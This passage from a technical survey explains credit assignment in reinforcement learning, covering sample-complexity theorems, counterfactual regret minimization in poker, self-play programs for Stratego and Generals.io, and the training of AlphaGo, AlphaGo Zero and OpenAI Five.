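A learner that chooses its own actions can collect the missing data. Chen and colleagues proved that such a learner can find a policy within ε of the best after about C × d × H³ / ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d measures how complicated the candidate functions are, and C is the coverage number of the best data anyone could collect in that environment. For a small table, C is at most S × A. The learner needs about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm with step rewards. Its candidates must include the right reward function and the right value function, and they must be able to represent the result of looking one step ahead from any candidate.

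The algorithm also has to explore in a way that exposes false reward functions. In the two-step example, a learner that first fits a reward function and then plans with it might settle on the false one. It would then pick action 2, get the 0.39 it predicted, and never discover its mistake. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues fits rewards and values together and gives more weight to explanations that predict a high total. It eventually tries action 1, and the total of 0.40 rules out the false function. The theorem covers the number of episodes but not computing time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm's central calculation is inefficient.

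They also constructed a task in which seeing only totals is exponentially worse. The learner has to find a hidden direction in a space of d dimensions by choosing from a long list of candidate directions. Let c be the match between its choice and the hidden direction, which is 1 for the correct candidate and at most 2/3 for all the others. The episode has two average rewards:

first reward = (1 + c + max(c − 2/3, 0)) / 3

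second reward = (1 − c) / 3

A learner that sees both rewards can estimate c from the second one. Each attempt tells it how close it is, as in a game of hot and cold, and it needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to d². But when the two rewards are added, c cancels:

total = (2 + max(c − 2/3, 0)) / 3

Every wrong candidate now has an average total of 2/3, however close it is to the correct one, which has 7/9. So the learner can only try candidates until it finds the right one. The proof allows about 1.5^(d/2) candidates in d dimensions, or roughly 640 million when d = 100.

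This is consistent with the polynomial guarantee, which grows with C, because C here is as large as the number of candidates. Step rewards let the learner use the pattern that connects the candidates, which it can't see from the totals.

The result is strong evidence that some tasks are impractical to learn without step feedback. It is weaker evidence about credit assignment, because no review of past episodes can recover c from the totals. The construction also requires the second step to cancel the first step's gain almost exactly, and the proof doesn't show how often real tasks work like that.

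In many language model tasks, intermediate steps have no hidden rewards, so any score for a step has to be an estimate of how much it helped. Jia and colleagues proved that a learner can use the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards without changing which policy is best, because the advantages along an episode add up, on average, to the improvement over that fixed policy.

Scoring each step by the expected reward still to come can mislead the learner by counting the same reward more than once. Suppose one route pays 0.8 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while another pays nothing at first and 0.6 at the second step. The step scores add up to 0.8 for the first route and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for the second, so the learner prefers the worse route. Scoring by advantage instead ranks the routes correctly. If the fixed policy picks between them by a coin toss, it earns 0.7 on average,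 so the first route has an advantage of +0.1 and the second −0.1, and the advantages at the second step are zero. The theorem assumes accurate estimates and good coverage, and it doesn't show that training on advantages is faster.

### When a record can't show whether an action helped

All these theorems assume that the learner knows which state it was in. If it doesn't, it may be unable to tell whether an action helped or did harm. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives an example in which a coin toss is hidden, the action always matches the coin, and the reward is always 1.

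To make this concrete, suppose an agent looks after a server that has a warning light. The light is on half the time. The agent reboots the server when the light is on and leaves it alone when the light is off, and the server always ends up working. The log records the action and the result but not the light. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

| Light | What the agent did | Result | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
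|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Rebooted | Success | Leaving it alone fails | Leaving it alone succeeds |
| Off | Left it alone | Success | Rebooting succeeds | Rebooting fails |

In world 1, rebooting always works and leaving the server alone works half the time, so rebooting raises the chance of success by 1/2. In world 2, leaving it alone always works and rebooting works half the time, so rebooting lowers the chance by 1/2. More log entries would look the same in both worlds, so a value function, a learned judge or a human reviewer with only the log would have to guess whether rebooting helps or hurts.

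The problem is that the agent's choice depended on something the log didn't record. If the agent had tossed its own coin, rebooting would have succeeded more often in world 1 and less often in world 2, and the log would show the difference. Zhang stated two conditions for comparing actions from records. Among cases with the same recorded state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how each action would have turned out, and both actions must have had some chance of being chosen.

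A language model that learns from its own attempts usually meets the first condition, because it picks each token at random with probabilities that depend on the preceding text. So the example is a bigger problem for learning from other people's logs than for REINFORCE, which learns from its own random choices.

Zhang also proved that an experimenter can estimate an action's effect without bias by restoring the exact state before the action. The experimenter runs the original action and an alternative from that state, lets both runs continue under the same policy and scoring rules, and averages the difference in reward. In the server example, one restored run with the light on and one with it off would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

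The estimate applies only to that alternative and that way of continuing. For example, a chess move that is good for one player may be a mistake for another who can't follow it up.

An unbiased estimate can also require many runs. If one action leads to success 60% of the time and the other 50%, each needs about 200 runs before the difference is two standard errors from zero. Those 400 runs test a single decision, whereas each ordinary training episode provides some evidence about every decision in it.

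Restoring a state can also be hard. A half-finished maths proof is easy to restore approximately, but an email that an agent has already sent to a customer is hard to undo. Feeding the same text back into a language model does not quite resume the original computation, and even resuming it exactly would not reset a website or database that the model has changed. Zhang recommended repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much their results vary.

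### Whether credit assignment needs a model

A learner that can't return to an earlier state and try a different action has to find out in some other way what that action would have led to. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that this requires a model, though he described this part of his post as intuitive and conjectural.

Demski's argument starts from a difference between predicting and acting. If a learner predicts rain and then observes sunshine, the observation shows what it should have predicted. But if it acts and receives a reward of 5, the reward doesn't show which actions produced it, or whether other actions would have produced 10. Demski concluded that learning to act has to build on learning to predict. The learner first learns a value function and then uses it to judge its actions.

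He gave the example of a company with low profits. Its managers know how product quality affects sales and how the production line affects quality, so they can trace low profits back to a problem on the production line. They can also recognise when a weak economy is the cause and keep a sound strategy.

A learner without such a model can make serious mistakes even when it compares whole strategies. Demski discussed a design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber in which the agent compares the average reward under a new strategy with its lifetime average, and undoes the change if the new average is lower. If the environment steadily lowers all rewards, every new strategy looks worse than earlier ones, so the agent undoes its improvements.

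Commenters on the original version of the post objected that policy gradient methods don't need a model. Williams's proof about REINFORCE supports their objection, because the algorithm never predicts what would have happened after a different action.

Demski answered that dividing experience into episodes is already a strong assumption, because it links each reward only to actions in the same episode. That is safe for chess, where one game doesn't affect the next, but an animal can't divide its life into unrelated attempts. He also called learning in a simulator "100% cheating", because the simulator is a good model that the learner didn't have to learn.

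REINFORCE can work without episodes if it credits every reward to all earlier actions, with less credit for older ones. Demski came to consider this a plausible counterexample, although he thought it might still depend on similar situations recurring. This method also has trouble with long delays. In one of his illustrations, the critical action comes at time 12 and the payoff at time 32. If credit falls by 10% per step, that action gets about 12% of the full amount. After a delay of 200 steps, it would get less than a billionth. If credit falls more slowly, older actions get more of it, but so do more irrelevant actions, which adds noise.

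If simulators, episode boundaries and value estimates all count as models, Demski's claim is hard to dispute, but it means only that a learner needs some assumption about which actions can affect which rewards. Even uniform reward spreading relies on such an assumption. The narrower claim, that a learner must predict the consequences of its actions, is false for tasks the learner can repeat many times. Demski named evolution as an exception, because each genome's reproductive success tests it directly. He added that an animal can't learn this way during its lifetime, because the test requires it to die.

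His argument is much stronger for a task that happens only once. The founder has one episode and can't restore the market of ten years ago to try another product. To judge whether an early decision caused the outcome, she has to use what she knows about how customers, employees and competitors respond, and that knowledge is also a model in the narrower sense.

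## Learning from regret in poker and other hidden-information games

Unlike the founder, a poker program can go back to a decision and work out what a different bet would have earned. Programs that do this learn from *regret*, which is how much better an alternative would have done than the choice actually made. Learning from regret produced the first programs to beat professionals at no-limit poker, and there is a mathematical proof that it works. More recent programs have mastered other hidden-information games without learning from regret.

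### Regret for a choice and for a strategy

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so the player gets −1. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won. The regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors.

A whole strategy can also have regret. If the player chooses rock ten times while the opponent plays paper six times and scissors four times, the player's total is −2. Choosing scissors every time would have earned 6, more than any other fixed choice, so the regret is 8 over ten rounds, or an average of 0.8 per round. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) defines a player's overall regret in this way, comparing what the player earned with what the best single strategy would have earned against the same play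 by the opponents.

The *regret-matching* rule turns these numbers into behaviour. The learner keeps a running total of regret for each action and plays each action with a probability proportional to its total. Actions with a negative total get probability zero, and if no total is positive, the learner picks at random. After losing with rock, it plays paper one third of the time and scissors two thirds. This is how two more rounds might go:

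| Round | Player | Opponent | Total regret (rock, paper, scissors) | Next mix (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Paper | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

In the third round, rock would have lost where paper drew, so its regret is −1 and its total falls back to zero.

REINFORCE would learn less from the first round. It uses only the fact that rock lost, so it makes rock less likely and, if the three actions started out equally likely, raises the probabilities of paper and scissors by the same amount. Regret matching also uses the fact that scissors would have won and paper would have drawn, which follows from the rules once the opponent's choice is known.

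Zinkevich and colleagues compare each action with the expected result of the current mix of actions, which is less noisy than the result of the one action played. They proved that, with this method, the average regret after T rounds of a one-decision game is at most the range of payoffs times √(number of actions)/√T. In rock-paper-scissors, this bound is 2√3/√T, or about 0.035 per round after 10,000 rounds, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound holds whatever the opponent does.

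### Counterfactual regret minimization step by step

A poker hand involves many decisions, so there are too many whole strategies to compare directly. Even 20 decision points with two actions each give about a million strategies. Zinkevich and colleagues introduced *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which keeps a separate regret total for each action at each decision point.

A decision point in poker is an *information set*, a group of situations that the player can't tell apart because they differ only in hidden cards. In a tiny poker game with a jack, a queen and a king, two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card. The first player has the queen and checks (passes without betting), and the opponent bets one more chip. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips if the opponent is bluffing with the jack and loses 2 if the opponent has the king. The opponent currently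 always bets with the king and bluffs half the time with the jack, while the first player folds half the time and calls half the time.

1. The algorithm works out how likely luck and the opponent are to produce this situation. The chance of getting the queen is 1/3. The opponent then holds a king or a jack with equal probability and bets 3/4 of the time overall, so the weight is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.
2. It values each action. Two thirds of the opponent's bets come from a king, so calling earns 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 2 = −2/3 on average. Folding earns −1.
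3. It compares each action with the current mix, which earns −5/6. Calling is better by 1/6 and folding is worse by 1/6.
4. It multiplies these differences by the weight of 1/4 and adds the results, +1/24 and −1/24, to the running totals.
5. It applies regret matching here and at every other information set of both players, and then starts again with the new strategies.

If this is the first round, the player now always calls with a queen. Bluffing with a jack then loses more money, so the opponent bluffs less once its totals are updated, and that change affects the player's next totals.

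The weight in step 1 leaves out the player's own probability of checking with a queen. The algorithm evaluates the decision as if the player had tried to reach it, so it keeps improving lines of play that its current strategy never chooses. Under equal credit, the algorithm would practice those lines too little to improve them.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at each information set. If the learner drives the regret at every information set towards zero, no whole strategy could have done much better. So a learner can sometimes find good strategies by assigning credit only to single decisions, if it weights those decisions correctly.

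### Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

The players' current strategies may keep fluctuating as each responds to the other, but their average strategies over all rounds approach a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose two CFR learners play many rounds, the first wins an average of v chips per round, and each has an average regret below a small number ε.

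The first player's regret is low, so no fixed strategy would have won more than v + ε against the second player's average strategy. The second player's regret is also low, and in a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so no fixed strategy of the second player could have held the first player's average strategy below v − ε. If both players use their average strategies, the first player's expected winnings therefore lie between v − ε and v + ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy.

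(At each information set, the average gives more weight to the rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to get there.)

An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game if the players take turns going first. This guarantee fails with three or more players, because two players can both gain at the expense of a third.

### What CFR has to know

CFR has to evaluate choices that the players didn't make. A person who folds usually never finds out what calling would have earned, but a program that plays itself can calculate this because it has the rules and both players' strategies. It doesn't need a judge to guess which moves were good, but it does need an accurate model of the game, which the rules of poker provide.

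Without that model, the program has to estimate the values from the games it happened to play, and these estimates can be very noisy. CFR weights a decision as though the player had tried to reach it, but the sampled games include that decision only as often as the player reached it. The program can correct for this by dividing by the player's own probability of getting there. If the player had to make ten earlier choices to get there, each with a probability of 1/2, the program multiplies the result by 1,024, so one rare game produces an enormous update. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, identify this noise as one reason neural networks have trouble learning from CFR's estimates, especially in games with many steps.

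### What the poker programs achieved

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. They shrank it by *abstraction*, which means treating similar situations as identical. In each round of betting, they sorted card sequences into ten groups by strength, which left about 1.65 × 10¹² states. They also sampled the cards on each iteration, so the program updated only a tiny part of the game at a time.

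The program ran two billion iterations in less than 14 days on four processors. A perfect opponent could then win only 2.2 thousandths of a bet per hand from its strategy, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The program's loss to a perfect opponent was already below 13 thousandths when it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. But these figures apply inside the simplified game, and an opponent in real poker can exploit differences between hands that the simplified game treats as the same.

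Four later programs took the method much further. Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus in 2015, and a group from Alberta and Prague presented DeepStack in 2017. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which played its match in 2017, and Pluribus, which they presented in 2019. The table gives the developers' published results, with margins in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

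| Program | Game | Opponents and hands | Margin | What it used besides regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Two-player limit hold'em | None, because the developers calculated its worst case | Loses less than 1 to a perfect opponent | About 68 days on 4,800 processors |
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit hold'em | 33 professionals, 44,852 hands | Won 492 | Search during play, and a neural network that estimated values |
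| Libratus | Two-player no-limit hold'em | 4 specialists, 120,000 hands | Won 147 | Abstraction, search during play, and overnight repair of gaps that opponents' bets had exposed |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit hold'em | 5 professionals at a time, 10,000 hands | Won 48 | Abstraction and search during play |

Cepheus is the clearest success for learning from regret, since it needed neither card abstraction nor search during play. Its developers called the game "essentially" solved because nobody could play enough hands in a lifetime to be confident that they were beating it.

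The other three played a version with freely chosen bet sizes, which is far too large to solve directly. Libratus and Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* notes that both used sampled forms of CFR for this. As they played, the two programs then computed a more detailed strategy for the part of the game they had reached. DeepStack had no blueprint and instead ran CFR again at each decision, looking a limited distance ahead and using its neural network to estimate the values beyond that.

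Regret matters in all of these programs, but the matches tested complete systems, so we can't tell how much of the margin came from regret and how much from search. The margins also differ in reliability. Pluribus's margin of 48 had a standard error of 25, so it was just under two standard errors above zero. Pluribus also played a six-player game, where CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so its success shows that CFR can work without that guarantee.

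These programs did nearly all of their learning before they played a human. CFR compares every available action over many simulated hands, rather than reviewing one lost hand and concluding that a certain bluff was the mistake. This assigns credit precisely, and the computation it requires is practical for a game with known rules.

### How regret relates to advantage

The difference in step 3, an action's value minus the value of the current mix, is also the action's advantage, which many policy gradient methods use as credit. So regret-based and policy gradient methods evaluate a decision in almost the same way but use the result differently.

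CFR evaluates every action available at a decision, while a policy gradient method usually evaluates only the action it took. CFR also weights each decision by the probability that chance and the other players' actions lead to it, leaving out the player's own probability of getting there. A policy gradient learner gets less training data from decisions its own policy rarely reaches. CFR computes its next strategy from the total of all past regrets, whereas policy gradient methods make a small change to the current policy and keep no such totals.

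The last difference matters when a situation changes. Dustin Morrill demonstrates this in his doctoral thesis, *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (2022), using matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The learner tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. Hedge, a method that keeps totals for every action as CFR does, performs well, while an ordinary policy gradient fails.

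With the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, an action's score changes on average by its probability times its advantage. Suppose the early rounds have reduced the learner's chance of playing tails to 0.1%. When the opponent switches to tails, the advantage of tails is about 2, but the average change in its score is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Hedge doesn't multiply by the probability, so it can recover hundreds of times faster.

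A simpler remedy is to reward the policy for staying somewhat random, so that no action's probability gets that close to zero. This was important in the recent comparisons with CFR.

### The 2025 comparison with policy gradients

For years, researchers had good reason to doubt that plain policy gradients could handle games with hidden information, because the players' strategies can cycle forever. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the other learns to play paper, the first then learns to play scissors, and so on. CFR avoids this by averaging the strategies from every round, but the average is awkward to compute with neural networks because each round's strategy is a different network.

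Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned them poorly. They took their cue from *magnetic mirror descent*, a policy gradient method that Samuel Sokota, one of the co-authors, had helped to develop. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest value of:

expected result − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (distance from the current policy)/η

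If the reference policy is purely random play, the second term rewards randomness. The last term prevents sudden changes. The numbers α and η set the strength of each term. The widely used method PPO (proximal policy optimization) has similar components, so Rudolph and colleagues expected it to do well too if they tuned it for hidden-information games.

They tested this on five games. One was a small version of liar's dice, in which players bluff about their hidden dice. The others were two versions of noughts and crosses and two of Hex on a 3-by-3 board, all with the opponent's moves concealed. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, few enough to calculate *exploitability*, the average amount that a perfect opponent would win.

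The comparison covered three ordinary policy gradient methods and four alternatives. Only one alternative, ESCHER, came from CFR. Two others learned best responses to earlier strategies, and the fourth, R-NaD, was a more specialised policy gradient method. For each game and method, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five settings ten more times. This made 7,000 runs of 10 million training steps each.

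The ordinary policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall, with roughly equal results. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. R-NaD and one of the best-response methods matched the ordinary policy gradients in a few cases but usually did worse. Direct matches between the trained policies gave similar results.

This is good evidence against the view that hidden information requires regret-based training, but weaker evidence that regret-based training is inferior. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one neural version of CFR, and they noted that the older methods have dozens of variants. Four of their five games resemble each other. They also saw signs that every method was still improving after 10 million steps, so longer training could change the ranking. They were testing a hypothesis they had published themselves, although they released their code and results so that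 others could check the tuning.

They also used a form of CFR themselves to compute an approximate equilibrium, which served as a near-perfect opponent in the direct matches. This version lists every information set in a table, and regret is still a standard way of solving games small enough for that. The comparison concerned the harder case, in which a neural network has to generalise from sampled games.

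Morrill's thesis predates the comparison, but exploitability scores don't settle its argument for regret. He argues that an agent should be judged by whether, given its own experience, it could have done better by changing its behaviour in some systematic way. This standard still makes sense if the environment changes or the other players are far from perfect. He also shows that it depends on which changes are considered, since an agent may have no regret about one kind of change and a lot about another. His argument supports using regret to measure good learning, but an agent trained by another method could still score well on that measure.

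The theoretical advantage of regret methods has also shrunk. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy gradient method playing against itself can approach an equilibrium of a slightly altered version of a two-player zero-sum game with hidden information. The guarantee covers only the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

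### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is a much larger test than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, in any of more than 10³³ ways, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A game often takes hundreds of moves. In two-player hold'em, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, so a program can keep a probability for each. Gabriele Farina, a co-developer of the Stratego program Ataraxos, told MIT News that the techniques for games like poker couldn't scale to Stratego, as Infobae reported in *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026).

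Google DeepMind's DeepNash, which used R-NaD without CFR or search, ranked among the top three Stratego players on the online platform Gravon in 2022. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues presented Ataraxos, which they described as vastly superhuman. Ataraxos played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1, according to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of the series by its developers, AtaraxosAI. It played a fixed strategy throughout, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from game to game.

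Infobae put the cost of training Ataraxos at less than $8,000, for 16 Nvidia H100 processors running for a week and four more for another four days. Its developers estimated that repeating DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Neither system used CFR, so this comparison doesn't show how much it costs to train a system to learn from regret.

Notes by the blogger chrisg777 (2025) on a guest lecture by Sokota describe how Ataraxos assigns credit. One network arranges the pieces and learns only from whether the program won or lost with that arrangement. Another chooses the moves and learns from advantage estimates, which combine the final result with a prediction of who is winning after each move. So the program spreads reward almost uniformly across the setup but assigns credit step by step during play.

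Ataraxos also compares its options before it moves. It uses another network to predict what the hidden pieces are, then simulates several moves ahead from plausible boards. It adjusts its choice based on the results, using a form of magnetic mirror descent. This serves some of the same purpose as CFR in the poker programs, but without keeping totals of regret.

Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand armies across a partly hidden map, is a simpler case. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program with plain policy gradients and a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, so they knew the regret-based alternative well. The team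 halved the computation needed for each training iteration by using only the moves with the highest advantage, which suggests that the program had little to learn from many of the other moves.

### One route among several

Ataraxos and the Generals.io program both beat the best human players at long games full of hidden information without accumulating regret, so regret is not strictly necessary for playing such games well. It also doesn't appear to be necessary to make learning practical, at least in games that a computer can simulate quickly. Regret is most useful where a program can list the decision points and calculate the value of every alternative, as Cepheus did.

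Both newer programs still estimated the advantage of individual moves, so they too tried to work out which moves had helped, and their results aren't evidence for giving every move equal credit. They could also practice easily. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). An agent with one long attempt at a real-world task can't practice like that, and it lacks the exact rules that CFR needs for its calculations.

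## What Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems needed

Unlike Ataraxos and the Generals.io program, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo spent one day of its training without estimating which moves had helped. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory, typically over about 150 moves. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

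### A day of equal credit in AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players on about 30 million positions. They then had a copy of this network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. REINFORCE gave every move of a won game the same credit and every move of a lost game the same blame. This self-play stage took one day on 50 graphics processors and covered 1.28 million games.

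The first pass subtracted no baseline. This probably did little harm, because a player that meets near-copies of itself wins about half its games, so its average score is already close to zero. The second pass used a value function as the baseline, which gave only a small improvement.

The new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network it had started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations before each move, while the network didn't look ahead at all. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

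This is good evidence that equal credit can work in a large game. The network improved over the course of a million games, even though Jang's example of one lucky move in 100 games suggests that noise should hide the useful signal. But the network already played competently when the stage began, so the result doesn't show what equal credit would have achieved from random play. The training also lasted only a day, so it doesn't show where the improvement would have stopped.

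### What the value network and tree search added

AlphaGo's developers used the improved network to train a value network, which predicts the winner from a single position. When they trained a value network on every position from a set of human games, it memorised the results, with a squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same final result, so a game with 200 positions provides far fewer than 200 independent examples. The developers solved this by having the program play 30 million new games and training on one position from each. The errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

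The finished program chose its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations of the game a little at a time. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
2. The policy network lists plausible next moves there, with a probability for each.
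3. The program estimates who is winning. AlphaGo averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a quick game played to the end by a smaller, faster policy.
4. The program uses this estimate to update the average for every move on the path it followed.

The most promising move in step 1 is the one with the highest score:

score = average estimate so far + c × network's probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

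The second part favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the weight of this part. In this example, c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A looked best at first, but the search then found a strong reply to it.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average estimated chance of winning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70 | 45% | 0.45 + 0.6 × 10/71 = 0.53 |
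| B | 30% | 25 | 55% | 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/26 = 0.67 |
| C | 10% | 5 | 30% | 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/6 = 0.47 |

The next simulation therefore tries B. If the averages stay the same, after 1,600 simulations the program will have tried A about 220 times, B about 1,366 times and C about 14 times. It then plays B, the move it has tried most often.

Silver and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by playing different versions of AlphaGo against each other and against other programs. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 230-point gap means the stronger player wins about 79% of the time.

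| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with the value network but no quick games | 2,177 |
| Search with quick games but no value network | 2,416 |
| Search with both | 2,890 |

Winning 80% of games corresponds to a gap of about 240 rating points, so the day of training that gave every move equal credit added roughly that much to the network's rating. Search and position evaluation together added about 1,370 points. The comparison is rough, because the 80% comes from games between two networks and the ratings come from a wider tournament.

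The finished AlphaGo used the imitation network in its search rather than the stronger network trained with equal credit. The imitation network worked better there, presumably because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. But the value network was better when it learned from the stronger network's games, so equal credit helped AlphaGo mainly by producing better training games for the value network.

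### AlphaGo Zero's better targets

AlphaGo Zero dropped the equal-credit stage. DeepMind (2017) described it as learning from AlphaGo itself rather than from humans. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started the system from random play and ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations before every move. They then trained the network to predict the search's recommendations. In the example above, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search visited them in proportions of about 14%, 85% and 1%, which became the network's new training target.

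One network predicts both the moves and the winner. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, training minimises:

(result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (search probability × log of network's probability)

The final result appears only in the first term. AlphaGo Zero still labels every position in the game with that result, but it uses the labels to train predictions, not to reward moves. The search then uses those predictions to compare individual moves.

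In *Eric Jang*, Jang said that this method improves the label for each move, meaning the answer the network should have given in that position, rather than trying to assign credit for wins. Even a lost game provides a better label for nearly every move, so the method never needs to find out which mistake lost the game. Jang tried taking this further in his own Go program. He picked old positions at random, discarded the move played and the winner, and ran a new search from each position with the current network. He reported moderate success.

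AlphaGo Zero therefore avoids credit assignment in the sense of tracing a result back to its cause. It still judges moves individually, which spreading the reward evenly across all moves does not do.

The new labels are better only if the value estimates are good. Jang described how training can go wrong when both sides always resign early. The network no longer trains on finished games and becomes worse at evaluating late positions. The search passes those errors back up the tree and may choose worse moves than the network would by itself. One remedy is to play some games to the end.

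After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, its network reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete system that had beaten Fan Hui. The network had learned much of what the search discovered during training, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 points.

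Some of the gain over earlier versions came from a new network design rather than better training targets. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, and the new design alone added about 1,200 points. They didn't train the new network with equal credit for comparison.

### Why this is hard to repeat in language

Jang gave several reasons in *Eric Jang* why tree search doesn't transfer easily to language models. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, so the search returns to good moves many times and its visit counts become informative. If each branch is a step of reasoning in words, a model will almost never produce exactly the same step twice, so nearly every branch has one visit and the counts provide little information. If each branch is a single token, the search may favour statements that are obviously correct but don't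 help solve the problem.

The search also needs a stopping point. In Go, a computer can score a finished board exactly, and a value network learns from those scores to judge unfinished games. The search can then stop after a few moves instead of playing every line to the end. Jang found that 50,000 games of random play on a small 9-by-9 board were enough to train a fairly good value network. Training a network to predict reliably whether an unfinished argument will work is much harder.

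He didn't rule the method out. Mathematics often involves trying a line of reasoning and going back if it fails, so it resembles a tree more than a business negotiation does. Patel pointed out that language models also do some of this in their own text, without a separate search algorithm. A model that abandons one approach and tries another is comparing alternatives, even if its training then gives every token the same credit.

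### OpenAI Five and twenty thousand decisions

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Much of the map is hidden. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) presented OpenAI Five, which controlled all five heroes on a team with copies of one network. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acted every 0.133 seconds, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game. Each decision was a choice among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

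When OpenAI introduced OpenAI Five in 2018, it said researchers had expected horizons this long to need hierarchical learning, in which one part of a system sets subgoals and another learns to reach them. OpenAI Five instead used PPO, the same general policy gradient method that did well in the hidden-information games.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months. At full speed, it processed about a million steps, or about a day and a half of play, every second. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. The games used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as which items to buy.

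This is strong evidence that a long game doesn't require an explicit hierarchy, but much weaker evidence for equal credit, because OpenAI Five assigned credit very differently.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, learned from wins and losses and also from rewards for events such as gathering resources. Its developers chose these rewards using their own knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues called the extra rewards important for successful training.

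OpenAI Five also had a value function, and it usually learned from a game before the game ended. In an early version, the machines that played the games sent their data only after each game had finished. By then the data could be several hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or harmful. The developers then had each machine send a fragment after every 34 seconds of play, and the value function estimated how the rest of the game would go.

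The credit for an action came from changes in that estimate and any rewards received along the way. The training method gave a change about 5% less weight for each step that separated it from the action. A change 20 steps later (about 2.7 seconds) counted for roughly 36% of its full value, and one 100 steps later (13 seconds) counted for less than 1%. The system therefore learned about distant consequences mostly through the value function.

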